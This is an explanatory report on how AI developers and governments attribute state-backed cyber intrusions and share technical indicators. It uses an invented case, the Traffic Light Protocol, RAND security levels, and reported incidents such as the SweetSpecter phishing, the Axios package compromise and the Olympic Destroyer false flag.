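# Public attribution and shared indicators for state cyber intrusions against AI developers

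## What are public attribution and shared indicators?

Public attribution is an open statement that a named person, group, company or state was responsible for a cyber operation. Shared indicators are technical traces of an operation, such as the internet addresses an intruder used, that a victim or government passes to others so they can look for the same intruder on their own networks. Both practices developed in response to espionage against ministries, telephone networks and defence contractors. AI developers are companies that train or host advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. They now face the same decisions because they hold things a foreign state may want to steal.

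An invented case illustrates the decisions involved. In March, Aldergate, an AI developer, notices a login to an engineer's account from a rented server in a country she has never visited. Someone has stolen her login details. For nine days the intruder has read internal documents, copied research notes and two managers' mailboxes, and tried but failed to open the storage that holds the company's models. Aldergate's security team finds the same small program on three machines. An outside security firm recognises it from an earlier case and suspects a foreign intelligence service.

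Aldergate can close the stolen account, wipe the machines and tell no one, unless the law requires it to report. It can tell the government, whose agencies may have seen the same intruder elsewhere, but it then gives up some control over what happens to the information. It can warn other AI developers, who are likely next victims, at the risk that word reaches the intruder or a journalist. It can tell the public about the intrusion, and it can also say who did it. Taking one of these steps doesn't oblige Aldergate to take the next. A warning is useful even if it doesn't name the intruder, because a rival developer can search its machines for the program without knowing which country, if any, sent it.

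### Intrusions, indicators and advisories

An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, accounts or networks. The Aldergate intrusion began when the thief used the engineer's login, and it would have counted as one even if the thief had copied nothing.

An intrusion is state-backed if a government carried it out, directed it or paid for it. If freelancers broke into Aldergate on their own initiative, and an intelligence officer learned of it and let them continue, that would be government awareness, which is a weaker claim. Real cases are often close to the boundary between the two. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF, a US military unit) traced a hacking group to a private company in Nanjing. They wrote that the company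 has business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security, and that the group's members have also bought and sold access to victims' networks on freelance markets. Their timeline of the group's targets runs from May 2018 to June 2026, and no entry records who ordered the work.

An indicator is a trace that others can search for. Aldergate has three sorts: the address of the rented server, the hash of the program (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) and a pattern of account behaviour, in which one engineer's account opened hundreds of documents at night. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the intruder's way of working, which here was to steal a login, enter from rented servers, read the internal documents first and then go for the models. Defenders can use indicators quickly, but indicators soon go out of date. The Nanjing group had moved its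 scanning system to a new internet domain by December 2025, so a defender who had blocked only the old one would have missed it. The group's method stayed much the same, and in both 2024 and 2026 it was using its own scanning tool, QScan, to find and exploit published flaws in its targets' software.

A joint advisory is a public document in which several agencies describe a threat and recommend defences, often with an attribution and indicators attached. If the government took up Aldergate's case, an advisory might describe the stolen login, list the hash and the addresses, and recommend checks for other developers, with or without naming Aldergate. The advisory on the Nanjing group is 36 pages long, and the list of indicators fills about twenty of them. Agencies from more than one country may sign the same advisory. In April 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan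 and elsewhere together warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were spying through hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Before Aldergate sends anyone a hash, it has to say how widely the recipient may share it. Security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. The definitions below follow version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples come from the invented case.

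| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the exchange | Aldergate's security chief tells four counterparts in a meeting that the intruder is still active |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Aldergate gives the hash to a security firm, which searches its customers' machines |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only | Aldergate tells another developer which of its internal tools the intruder got into |
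| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A closed mailing list of security staff receives a description of the stolen login |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A joint advisory prints the hash and the addresses |

The source chooses the label and may add restrictions. A recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. If the source does not define the "community" for TLP:GREEN, the term means the whole cybersecurity and defence community. An "organisation" can mean all the members of an information-sharing body.

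TLP has no legal force, as the White House noted in *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024). It depends on recipients wanting to keep receiving warnings. TLP:CLEAR, the least restrictive label, allows a document to reach organisations well outside the field it concerns. For example, WaterISAC is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a member body through which a sector exchanges threat information, for the water sector. In September 2026 it relayed a federal advisory about AI companies under that label, according to its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

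### Forms of attribution, from weakest to strongest

Attributions differ in who signs them and in what the signer stands to lose by being wrong. Having more to lose shows greater commitment to the claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. A security firm with good logs can be right when a minister is mistaken. Whoever signs the attribution, analysts may have low, moderate or high confidence in it, depending on the quality of their evidence.

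The weakest form of public attribution is an unnamed official's statement to a reporter. On 24 November 2026, The New York Times reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had found an intrusion in an unclassified system for analysing public information. Backus and Miller (2026) wrote that day in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that it was unclear who was responsible. A Times reporter, Dustin Volz, was already posting that "early clues suggest China may be responsible", while warning that the investigation was in its very early stages, as quoted in Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026). CNN, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, reported early signs that the hackers worked from China but left open whether the Chinese government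 was involved.

Ten days later, on 4 December, the Times made a firmer and broader claim, again citing US officials. It reported that China-linked hackers were "most likely responsible" for breaches at several agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, in the wording of Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. The Reuters version, in Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), describes the hackers only as "suspected". None of these accounts points to published evidence that would explain the change. In November, two of CNN's sources had thought the CIA breach was unrelated to an earlier hack of an FBI criminal database, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). The December report named China-linked hackers as the likely culprits in both. Both accounts could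 be right, since two separate groups can each have links to China, but an outside reader cannot check.

Much of the public case rests on officials' belief that the intruders used Artex, an AI-driven hacking program that a Chinese engineer had released to the public in July. This is weak evidence of who they were, because researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control consoles by early November, and the FBI's alert of 13 November described malicious use by several different actors. As Pavithran points out in *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the alert did not connect the tool to the agency breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft had separately reported that a "China-aligned" group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this does not show that the same group breached the CIA's system. The White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and CISA, the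 US civilian cyber-defence agency, declined to comment. No one would have to withdraw the claim if it turned out to be wrong. The Chinese embassy called the allegations politically motivated disinformation.

A security firm's group name is a stronger form of attribution, because the firm is publicly identified as its source and rivals can test it. The name refers to a cluster of activity that the firm's analysts think is the work of one actor. That activity need not involve a government, and different firms draw the boundaries of these clusters differently. When CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers that August, it listed Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike as industry names for a group whose reported activity "overlaps" with what the agencies had observed, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are the same. If the firm that Aldergate hired published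 its findings under its own name for the group, readers would first have to work out whether the group was new.

The victim's own statement comes next. Aldergate has first-hand evidence, and its executives answer to customers and shareholders for what they publish. But Aldergate sees only its own network. It can describe the program and the rented server with authority, but it may have to rely on someone else for the link to an intelligence service.

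An agency advisory adds what a government knows from other victims and from its own intelligence collection, and it can also be much more specific. In the advisory on the Nanjing group, the FBI, NSA and CNMF name the company, list its business partners and report that Chinese government personnel in four places used the group's network for hiding traffic. The title calls the group "China-linked", which does not amount to a claim of state backing. The August 2025 advisory calls the hackers it describes "state-sponsored", which is a claim of state backing.

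A joint government statement commits several governments politically, and each must be satisfied with the evidence or willing to take an ally's word. Sanctions also impose a consequence. A finance ministry freezes the assets of a named company or officer and forbids its own citizens to deal with them. For Aldergate, the sanctioned party might be a front company that rented the servers.

The top level is an indictment, in which prosecutors charge named people with specific crimes. In the United States, a grand jury has to find probable cause, and prosecutors have to expect that they could prove the case in open court. An indictment is still an accusation, and if the two officers charged over Aldergate stay in their own country, no court will test the charges against them.

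### What a state wants from an AI developer

The most valuable target for an intruder is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused a long study of AI security on weights because they embody the data, research and computing power that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 alone. A thief who has the weights can skip that investment. He needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and he can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. However, the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing the theft as the data is copied out.

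Research secrets offer no such chance. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods and know-how that make one developer's models better than another's. These are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a short conversation. In the invented case, the intruder failed to reach the weights but stole the research notes, which may be more useful than the weights to a state whose developers already have the computing power.

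Credentials are mostly useful for reaching other data and systems. One engineer's login gave access to Aldergate's documents, and a customer's stolen key might give access to that customer's systems. Staff email shows who works on what, who is unhappy and whom a forged message would fool. Customer data can itself be intelligence. Specialists said of the CIA breach that although the material in the system was public, a record of analysts' searches would show what they were watching and what they had overlooked. What a ministry or a bank types into an AI model is revealing in the same way.

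It is harder to establish how often states go after each of these. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies and described AI capabilities as a main goal. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and it can count only those that someone detected and tied to a state.

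### Three kinds of event, one word

Writers on AI security use "attack" for three different things.

A break-in is an intrusion at the developer, like the one at Aldergate. In extraction, someone copies a model's abilities through its public interface by opening accounts, asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a step called distillation. *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, from Intelligence Community News, reports that the US agencies acknowledged in the September 2026 advisory on Chinese AI companies that distillation is generally a legitimate technique. The dispute is over distillation that breaks the provider's terms. The third kind is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system against other people. The Artex reports fall under misuse because the intruders used AI as a tool and the reported victims were government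 agencies.

The agencies used the word "campaigns" for distillation in their title, but the trade press wrote "attacks" in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A reader who saw only the first headline could reasonably conclude that Chinese companies had hacked American ones. Still, the word has some justification, since RAND lists extraction and distillation among its 38 "attack vectors" for stealing weights. That grouping makes sense for a defender who cares about losing the model's abilities, regardless of how they are taken.

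Attribution depends heavily on the attacker's route. An intrusion leaves file hashes and server addresses, and the suspect may be an intelligence service. Extraction leaves account registrations, payment details and patterns of questions, and the suspect is usually a competitor. After misuse, the victim or whoever ran the model may hold the best evidence. One operation can also combine two routes. For example, a competitor that sends its questions through stolen customer accounts has committed both an intrusion and an extraction.

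### RAND's five security levels

How surprising a break-in is depends on which attacks the developer's security was built to withstand. RAND grades this on a scale from SL1 to SL5, with each level including the protections of those below it. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state groups, which the most capable states can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant for the few operations to which such a state gives top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach it. A developer at SL3 that loses its research notes to an intelligence service has therefore not necessarily been careless. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not a standard.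 The specialists it consulted largely agreed about the lower two levels but disagreed widely about the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anthropic says RAND has since assessed the company without access to its systems.

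## Which state-backed operations against AI developers are publicly known?

Only a handful of operations are public, and for most of them the evidence of government involvement is thin. In 2024 a group that analysts suspect is based in China tried to infect the computers of OpenAI's staff. In March 2026 hackers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in Axios, free software that OpenAI and many other companies use. The code ran in the process OpenAI uses to certify its Mac apps. OpenAI says that the first attack failed and that the second probably took nothing.

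That count excludes cases of misuse, which developers also publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's model, Claude, against ministries, embassies and drone makers.

### The phishing of OpenAI staff in 2024

In May 2024 someone sent emails with a malicious attachment to fewer than ten people, all seemingly connected directly to one leading American AI organisation. The email security company Proofpoint described the campaign at the time in its *Security Brief* but did not name the organisation. That October, OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that a group of that name had targeted its employees in May. Both companies described an attachment called "some problems.zip", and OpenAI credited Proofpoint for its picture of the email, so they were evidently writing about the same campaign.

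The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the file inside the attachment would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages and silently installed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan. This type of program lets a distant operator control the machine, and SugarGh0st's operator could have recorded keystrokes, taken screenshots and copied files. Proofpoint did not think the malware was technically sophisticated, but was struck by the narrow choice of targets and the sender's interest in reaching "technical personnel".

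OpenAI learned of the emails from what it called a credible outside source. Its security team contacted the employees and found that existing controls had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The group had also emailed employees' personal addresses. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI said those attempts were also unsuccessful, but its case study describes only the controls on corporate email.

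The evidence about who sent the emails is limited. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023 and suggested that its operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of language in the group's earlier campaigns, but wrote that it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It tracked the group as UNK_SweetSpecter, with the "UNK" prefix marking activity it has not yet seen enough of to assign a permanent number. The malware alone can't identify the sender, because Cisco Talos later noted its wider adoption against different kinds of target.

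OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", and Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote of "apparent ties to China". Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Neither company claimed that the Chinese government had directed or paid for the campaign, so calling SweetSpecter state-backed goes further than either did.

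Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The timing adds little, because Proofpoint first saw the attachment the same day, so the report can hardly have prompted the campaign, although earlier moves towards restrictions might have.

Within weeks, Proofpoint published indicators that other possible victims could use: five file hashes, the domain and IP address of the malware's control server, and three network detection signatures. It warned that other attackers had also used one of the hashed files, so finding that file alone was not enough to conclude that SweetSpecter had been there.

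While examining the group's infrastructure, OpenAI found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers. The account holders had asked about known software flaws, how to debug code for sending text messages in bulk, and which attachment names would get past filters. The group had therefore been misusing ChatGPT against others while trying to break into OpenAI. OpenAI judged that the model had given the operators nothing they couldn't have found in public sources.

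### The poisoned Axios package

Axios is a library of ready-made code that handles web requests for JavaScript programs. Developers download it from npm, a public collection of code libraries, usually through automated tools that fetch the latest version without anyone looking at it. It has more than 100 million downloads a week.

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over an Axios maintainer's account and added a malicious package to two releases. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) date the tampering to a roughly three-hour period that night. When a computer installed either release, npm automatically ran a script from the added package. The script checked whether the machine ran Windows, macOS or Linux, fetched a matching backdoor and tried to delete its traces. The backdoor contacted the attacker's server every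 60 seconds for instructions and could list files and run commands.

Larsen and colleagues, of Google's threat intelligence group, attributed the attack to UNC1069, which they describe as a financially motivated group with a North Korean "nexus". They recognised the backdoor as a new version of one the group had used before, and found connections between the attacker's server and infrastructure from the group's earlier operations. They did not state a confidence level or claim that the North Korean government had ordered the attack. According to VPN Central's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*, CrowdStrike at first attributed the attack with moderate confidence to STARDUST CHOLLIMA, its own name for the group. By June, a CrowdStrike press release stated the link without that qualification.

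OpenAI reported on 10 April 2026, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, that an automated job it used to sign its Mac apps had downloaded and run one of the poisoned Axios releases. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could try to pass off their own program as ChatGPT.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data or intellectual property, or altered its software. OpenAI traced the problem to its own settings. The job accepted whatever code currently carried a given label, when it should have been tied to one fixed version,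 and it imposed no waiting period on new packages.

OpenAI did not name an attacker in its statement. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* connected the company to North Korea by combining OpenAI's account of its own systems with other companies' findings about the attacker. Both are well supported, but they don't show that North Korean hackers targeted OpenAI in particular. An attacker who poisons a package as popular as Axios reaches everyone who installs it, and Google describes the group as financially motivated.

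Google published its indicators on the day of the attack: seven file hashes, five network entries (one marked as only suspected to belong to the group) and three rules for searching files for the malware. Defenders could also search for the malicious package by name without having to decide who had planted it.

A similar attack in May 2026 did take data from OpenAI, but no one has publicly attributed it to a state. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported that malware from another poisoned npm package had infected two employees' devices and reached some of its internal code repositories. The attacker copied what OpenAI called "limited credential material". The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI did not say whether those were among the stolen credentials, but replaced them as a precaution. After the Axios attack, it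 had begun introducing stricter controls, but the two devices had not yet received them. OpenAI named no attacker this time either, and its statement gives no basis for listing the incident as a state operation.

### TA419 posed as Anthropic but targeted policy experts

In February 2026, a group that Proofpoint tracks as TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. The subject line was a request for feedback on the "Military Integration of Claude", which was then being publicly debated. Proofpoint disclosed the group that September in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026).

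TA419 used an Anthropic employee's name to win the trust of its targets, who were not AI developers. It did not break into Anthropic. In July it used the names of Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker in the same way. The group has targeted staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. Criminals also use AI companies' names. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes several such campaigns and states that they did not involve a compromise of the companies' services.

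The first email contained no link. It might invite the target to join an invented advisory committee on AI policy or contribute to a Senate report on export controls. If the target replied, TA419 sent a link that led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a fake login window drawn inside the page. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the page passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft in real time. The login succeeded even if it required a one-time code, and the page could capture the session cookie, a small file that lets an attacker use the account without logging in again.

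Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned" and judges that its campaigns likely serve Chinese intelligence objectives, specifically an interest in where US policy on AI is heading. It bases this judgement at least partly on the group's choice of targets. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that Proofpoint had previously seen the group pursue specialists in defence, energy and foreign policy, and regards the AI work as an extension of that. The publicly known domains include misspellings of the Heritage Foundation's name and an imitation of the Japanese defence minister's website. Help Net Security describes what the fake login page was designed to capture, but does not identify anyone who lost an account to it.

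| Case | Target | Method | Attribution | Published indicators | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, May 2024 | OpenAI staff | Emails with a malicious attachment | OpenAI: suspected China-based; Proofpoint: traces of Chinese, nothing stronger | Five file hashes, one domain, one address, three network signatures | Nothing, according to OpenAI |
| Axios, March 2026 | Anyone who installed the package, including OpenAI | Malicious code in a software update | Larsen and colleagues: North Korea-nexus group, no confidence level; CrowdStrike: moderate confidence at first | Seven file hashes, five network entries, three search rules | From OpenAI, probably nothing |
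| TanStack, May 2026 | Users of the package, including OpenAI | Malicious code in a software package | None from OpenAI | None from OpenAI | Some OpenAI credentials |
| TA419, February and July 2026 | AI policy experts, not developers | Impersonation and a fake login page | Proofpoint: China-aligned, likely serving Chinese intelligence objectives | Imitation domains | No loss named |

### What CrowdStrike's 58% counts

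Individual cases can't show how often states target AI developers, so writers on the subject often cite CrowdStrike's figure on technology-sector intrusions, which is more than 58% for China-linked groups from April 2025 to March 2026. TechInformed reported that the sector covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. It may include AI developers, but the figure doesn't show how many of the intrusions, if any, affected them.

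It is also a share of state-sponsored intrusions only. Financially motivated attacks made up 65% of all "interactive" operations (those with a person at the keyboard) against the sector.

The base of the 58% figure is unclear. CrowdStrike (2026) described it as a share of "targeted" intrusions in its press release, but as a share of "interactive" ones on its podcast page. In the same press release, it attributed 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions to a single North Korean group, whose members get remote IT jobs at technology firms under false identities and send the proceeds home. The two percentages add up to 105, so they can't be shares of the same total. "Targeted" may exclude the job fraud, which would make sense because someone seeking a salary has less reason to target a particular firm. The highlights in the release do not explain the difference.

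The release's findings are more cautious than its headline, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026), CrowdStrike said the activity "appears driven" by several interests, including intellectual property, access to the victims' customers, and AI capabilities as likely high-value targets. This is a judgement about motive, not an account of what was stolen. The release names five China-linked groups but no AI developer that any of them broke into. Its most concrete example is a password-spraying campaign, in which the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The campaign affected more than 340 organisations, most of them American and not all of them technology firms.

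CrowdStrike monitors so many networks that it is well placed to notice spies targeting technology firms, and its commercial interest does not make its figures wrong. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington responded that China opposes hacking and rejected what they called smears "under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms*.

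### The reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Few break-ins are publicly known, but how much that tells us depends partly on how well the developers could resist or notice one. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale, a level not meant to stop the leading state groups. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the account, according to Daily Sabah.

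Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its systems and, in comments carried by Khaleej Times, said it limits what it publishes about its security controls to avoid helping attackers. An outside assessor can miss both protections the company doesn't disclose and weaknesses only an insider would see, so the real level of security could be higher or lower than assessed. RAND did not return Reuters' messages, and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

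But Anthropic conceded much of the substance in an August 2026 risk report. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is better evidence than the leaked rating because it comes from people who do have access and had a commercial reason to claim stronger protection.

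Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She argued that to improve, they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over their software suppliers and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. OpenAI's own disclosures offer some support for her point about suppliers, since the Axios and TanStack incidents both came through outside software.

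### Why the silence about stolen weights is hard to interpret

No one has reported that a state took a leading model's weights in any of these cases. This could mean that no state has stolen any, that a theft went unnoticed, or that a developer or government noticed one and kept quiet.

The first possibility is plausible because the size of the weights makes a theft easier to notice, and a state that mainly wants a model's abilities may find distillation cheaper than a break-in. But RAND estimated in 2024 that the most capable state would have a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, against less than 20% for an amateur. The estimate covers only one step of a theft, but it gives little reason to assume that an attempt would fail. At that time, developers had not widely adopted even the measures RAND recommended taking first, such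 as keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems.

The known cases also left traces that outsiders could find, which a theft of model weights might not. An outside security team spotted the SweetSpecter emails and told OpenAI. The attack on Axios took place in a public software store, and TA419 wrote to people at many different institutions. An intruder who stayed inside one developer's network would leave far fewer such traces, so the public would depend on the developer to detect and disclose the intrusion. OpenAI took about five months to disclose the SweetSpecter attempt, which it says failed.

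Proofpoint, Google and CrowdStrike are American companies, and the developers in their cases are American too. Their findings are little help in judging whether a state has broken into a developer in Paris or Hangzhou, or whether American agencies have broken into Chinese developers. Even for the American developers, the absence of a reported theft is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would probably have become public, and nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can estimate that well.

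## How do investigators decide that a state was responsible?

Investigators usually start by grouping technical traces that seem to come from one intruder. They then compare the group with known intruders, look for the people or organisation behind it, and ask whether those people work for a government. The evidence tends to get thinner at each step. Proofpoint could describe the emails sent to OpenAI's staff in detail, including the file hashes, but could say little about the sender beyond traces of Chinese.

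Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker would run it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why they did it. Forensic traces can often show how an intruder got in, but they don't record a motive, so analysts have to form hypotheses about it and test them. More technical detail doesn't necessarily help, because a team can analyze a piece of malware line by line without learning who ordered its use.

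An investigation can begin before the victim detects anything. A government may learn from its own spying that someone plans to break into Aldergate, the AI developer in the invented case, and warn the company. An investigation can also stop early. Rid and Buchanan point out that damage largely determines how much anyone spends on attribution, and that a company may ignore a breach that seems harmless. If Aldergate had lost nothing it cared about, it might have closed the stolen account and never asked who used it.

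### The four steps

Investigators first decide which traces belong together. Aldergate has one stolen login, one rented server and the same small program on three machines, all within nine days. These traces may not all come from a single intruder, although that is the obvious explanation. Two intruders can be inside a network at once, and a rented server's address passes to a new customer when the rental ends. Grouping by tool is especially risky if the tool is public. Two break-ins that involve Artex, for example, may have nothing else in common.

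Next, investigators compare the group with known clusters of activity, mainly by looking at malware and infrastructure. Google's analysts relied on both when they linked the poisoned Axios package to a North Korea-nexus group. The two together are stronger evidence than either alone, since hackers sell, steal and copy each other's code. Servers can mislead too, because several groups may rent from the same company, and an intruder can route an attack through a machine that belongs to someone uninvolved.

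Investigators rely heavily on operators' mistakes to link a cluster to people. An operator might check a personal mailbox from the server he uses for attacks, or leave his username in a file. Working hours can also narrow the search. If the intruder is active from nine to six in one time zone and stops for a country's public holidays, he may well live there. But China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, an operator can work nights, and software can run at any hour. An operator can also fake a mistake. Planting one nickname is easy, though keeping up a false identity for years without a slip takes more effort.

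Investigators need evidence of orders, payment or employment to link the people behind an intrusion to a state. Intruders rarely leave such evidence on a victim's network. The choice of targets helps, but more than one government wants to know about American AI policy, and a freelancer may steal what he expects a government to buy. Even when investigators can name the company involved, they may not be able to tell whether it was working for a state. The Nanjing group, for example, had business ties to the Ministry of State Security but also did freelance work.

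Secret intelligence can close this gap. An agency may have intercepted the order, recruited someone in the office or broken into the attackers' computers. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its "aperture", a term they borrow from the intelligence community. A security firm's aperture is much narrower than a large intelligence agency's. But the agency usually can't publish its best evidence without losing the source, so readers have to take its word. The source can also be wrong or lying.

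The conclusion that a state was responsible is less certain than any single step leading to it. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that the traces belong to one known cluster, 80% sure that a certain company runs that cluster if so, and 70% sure that a state ordered the company's work if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

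In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. Several security companies examined the malware, known as Olympic Destroyer, and suspicion fell on Russia, China and North Korea, according to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*. Within days of the attack, the intelligence company Recorded Future wrote in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that similarities in the code had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution. It added that someone might have deliberately mixed code from different sources to confuse researchers.

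The best lead pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Analysts writing on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, described two similarities between Lazarus's malware and the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files. Both overwrote files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes, which the analysts considered a weak link. The second, much more striking similarity was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most of the programs they build. It lists the tools used to build the program. The wiper's header was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program and matched no other file in Kaspersky's database, SecurityWeek reported.

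The analysts then compared the header with the program it was attached to. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolkit, as the tool used to build the wiper. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with the kind of instructions that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built a near-identical program with the 2010 version, it had a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

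They found another copy of the wiper, which someone had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service from France on the day of the attack. This copy's header appeared genuine. The copy also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a machine down, and its timestamp was later than that morning's attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky believed the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header. Timestamps can be forged too, but the evidence that the first header was fake doesn't depend on this timestamp.

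Kaspersky had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February but held back because it "seemed too good to be true". Its researcher Vitaly Kamluk told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers evidently expected someone to find the match and thought a forgery would be very hard to prove. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) mentioned sanctions and even war among the possible results of wrongly blaming North Korea.

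Exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, and a hosting company that accepted Bitcoin, as the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had done earlier. Thousands of other customers had also used these services. The British government publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a page from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE.

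Kaspersky published the hashes of both copies of the wiper and described its test, so a rival with the same files could repeat the comparison. Its motives therefore hardly matter on the central point, though a reader might wonder why a Russian company would clear North Korea or mention Sofacy.

### What a second clue is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how clues combine. Suppose that before looking at the forensic evidence, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that state A broke into Aldergate. She then learns that the intruder's program resembles one that state A's hackers have used. The value of this clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the resemblance if state A were responsible divided by the probability of seeing it if someone else were. She puts this ratio at 4.

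The calculation is easiest in odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by the first clue's ratio of 4 gives 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. If a second clue, such as an operator's mistake, has a ratio of 3 and is independent of the first, the odds become 36 to 7, or about 84%.

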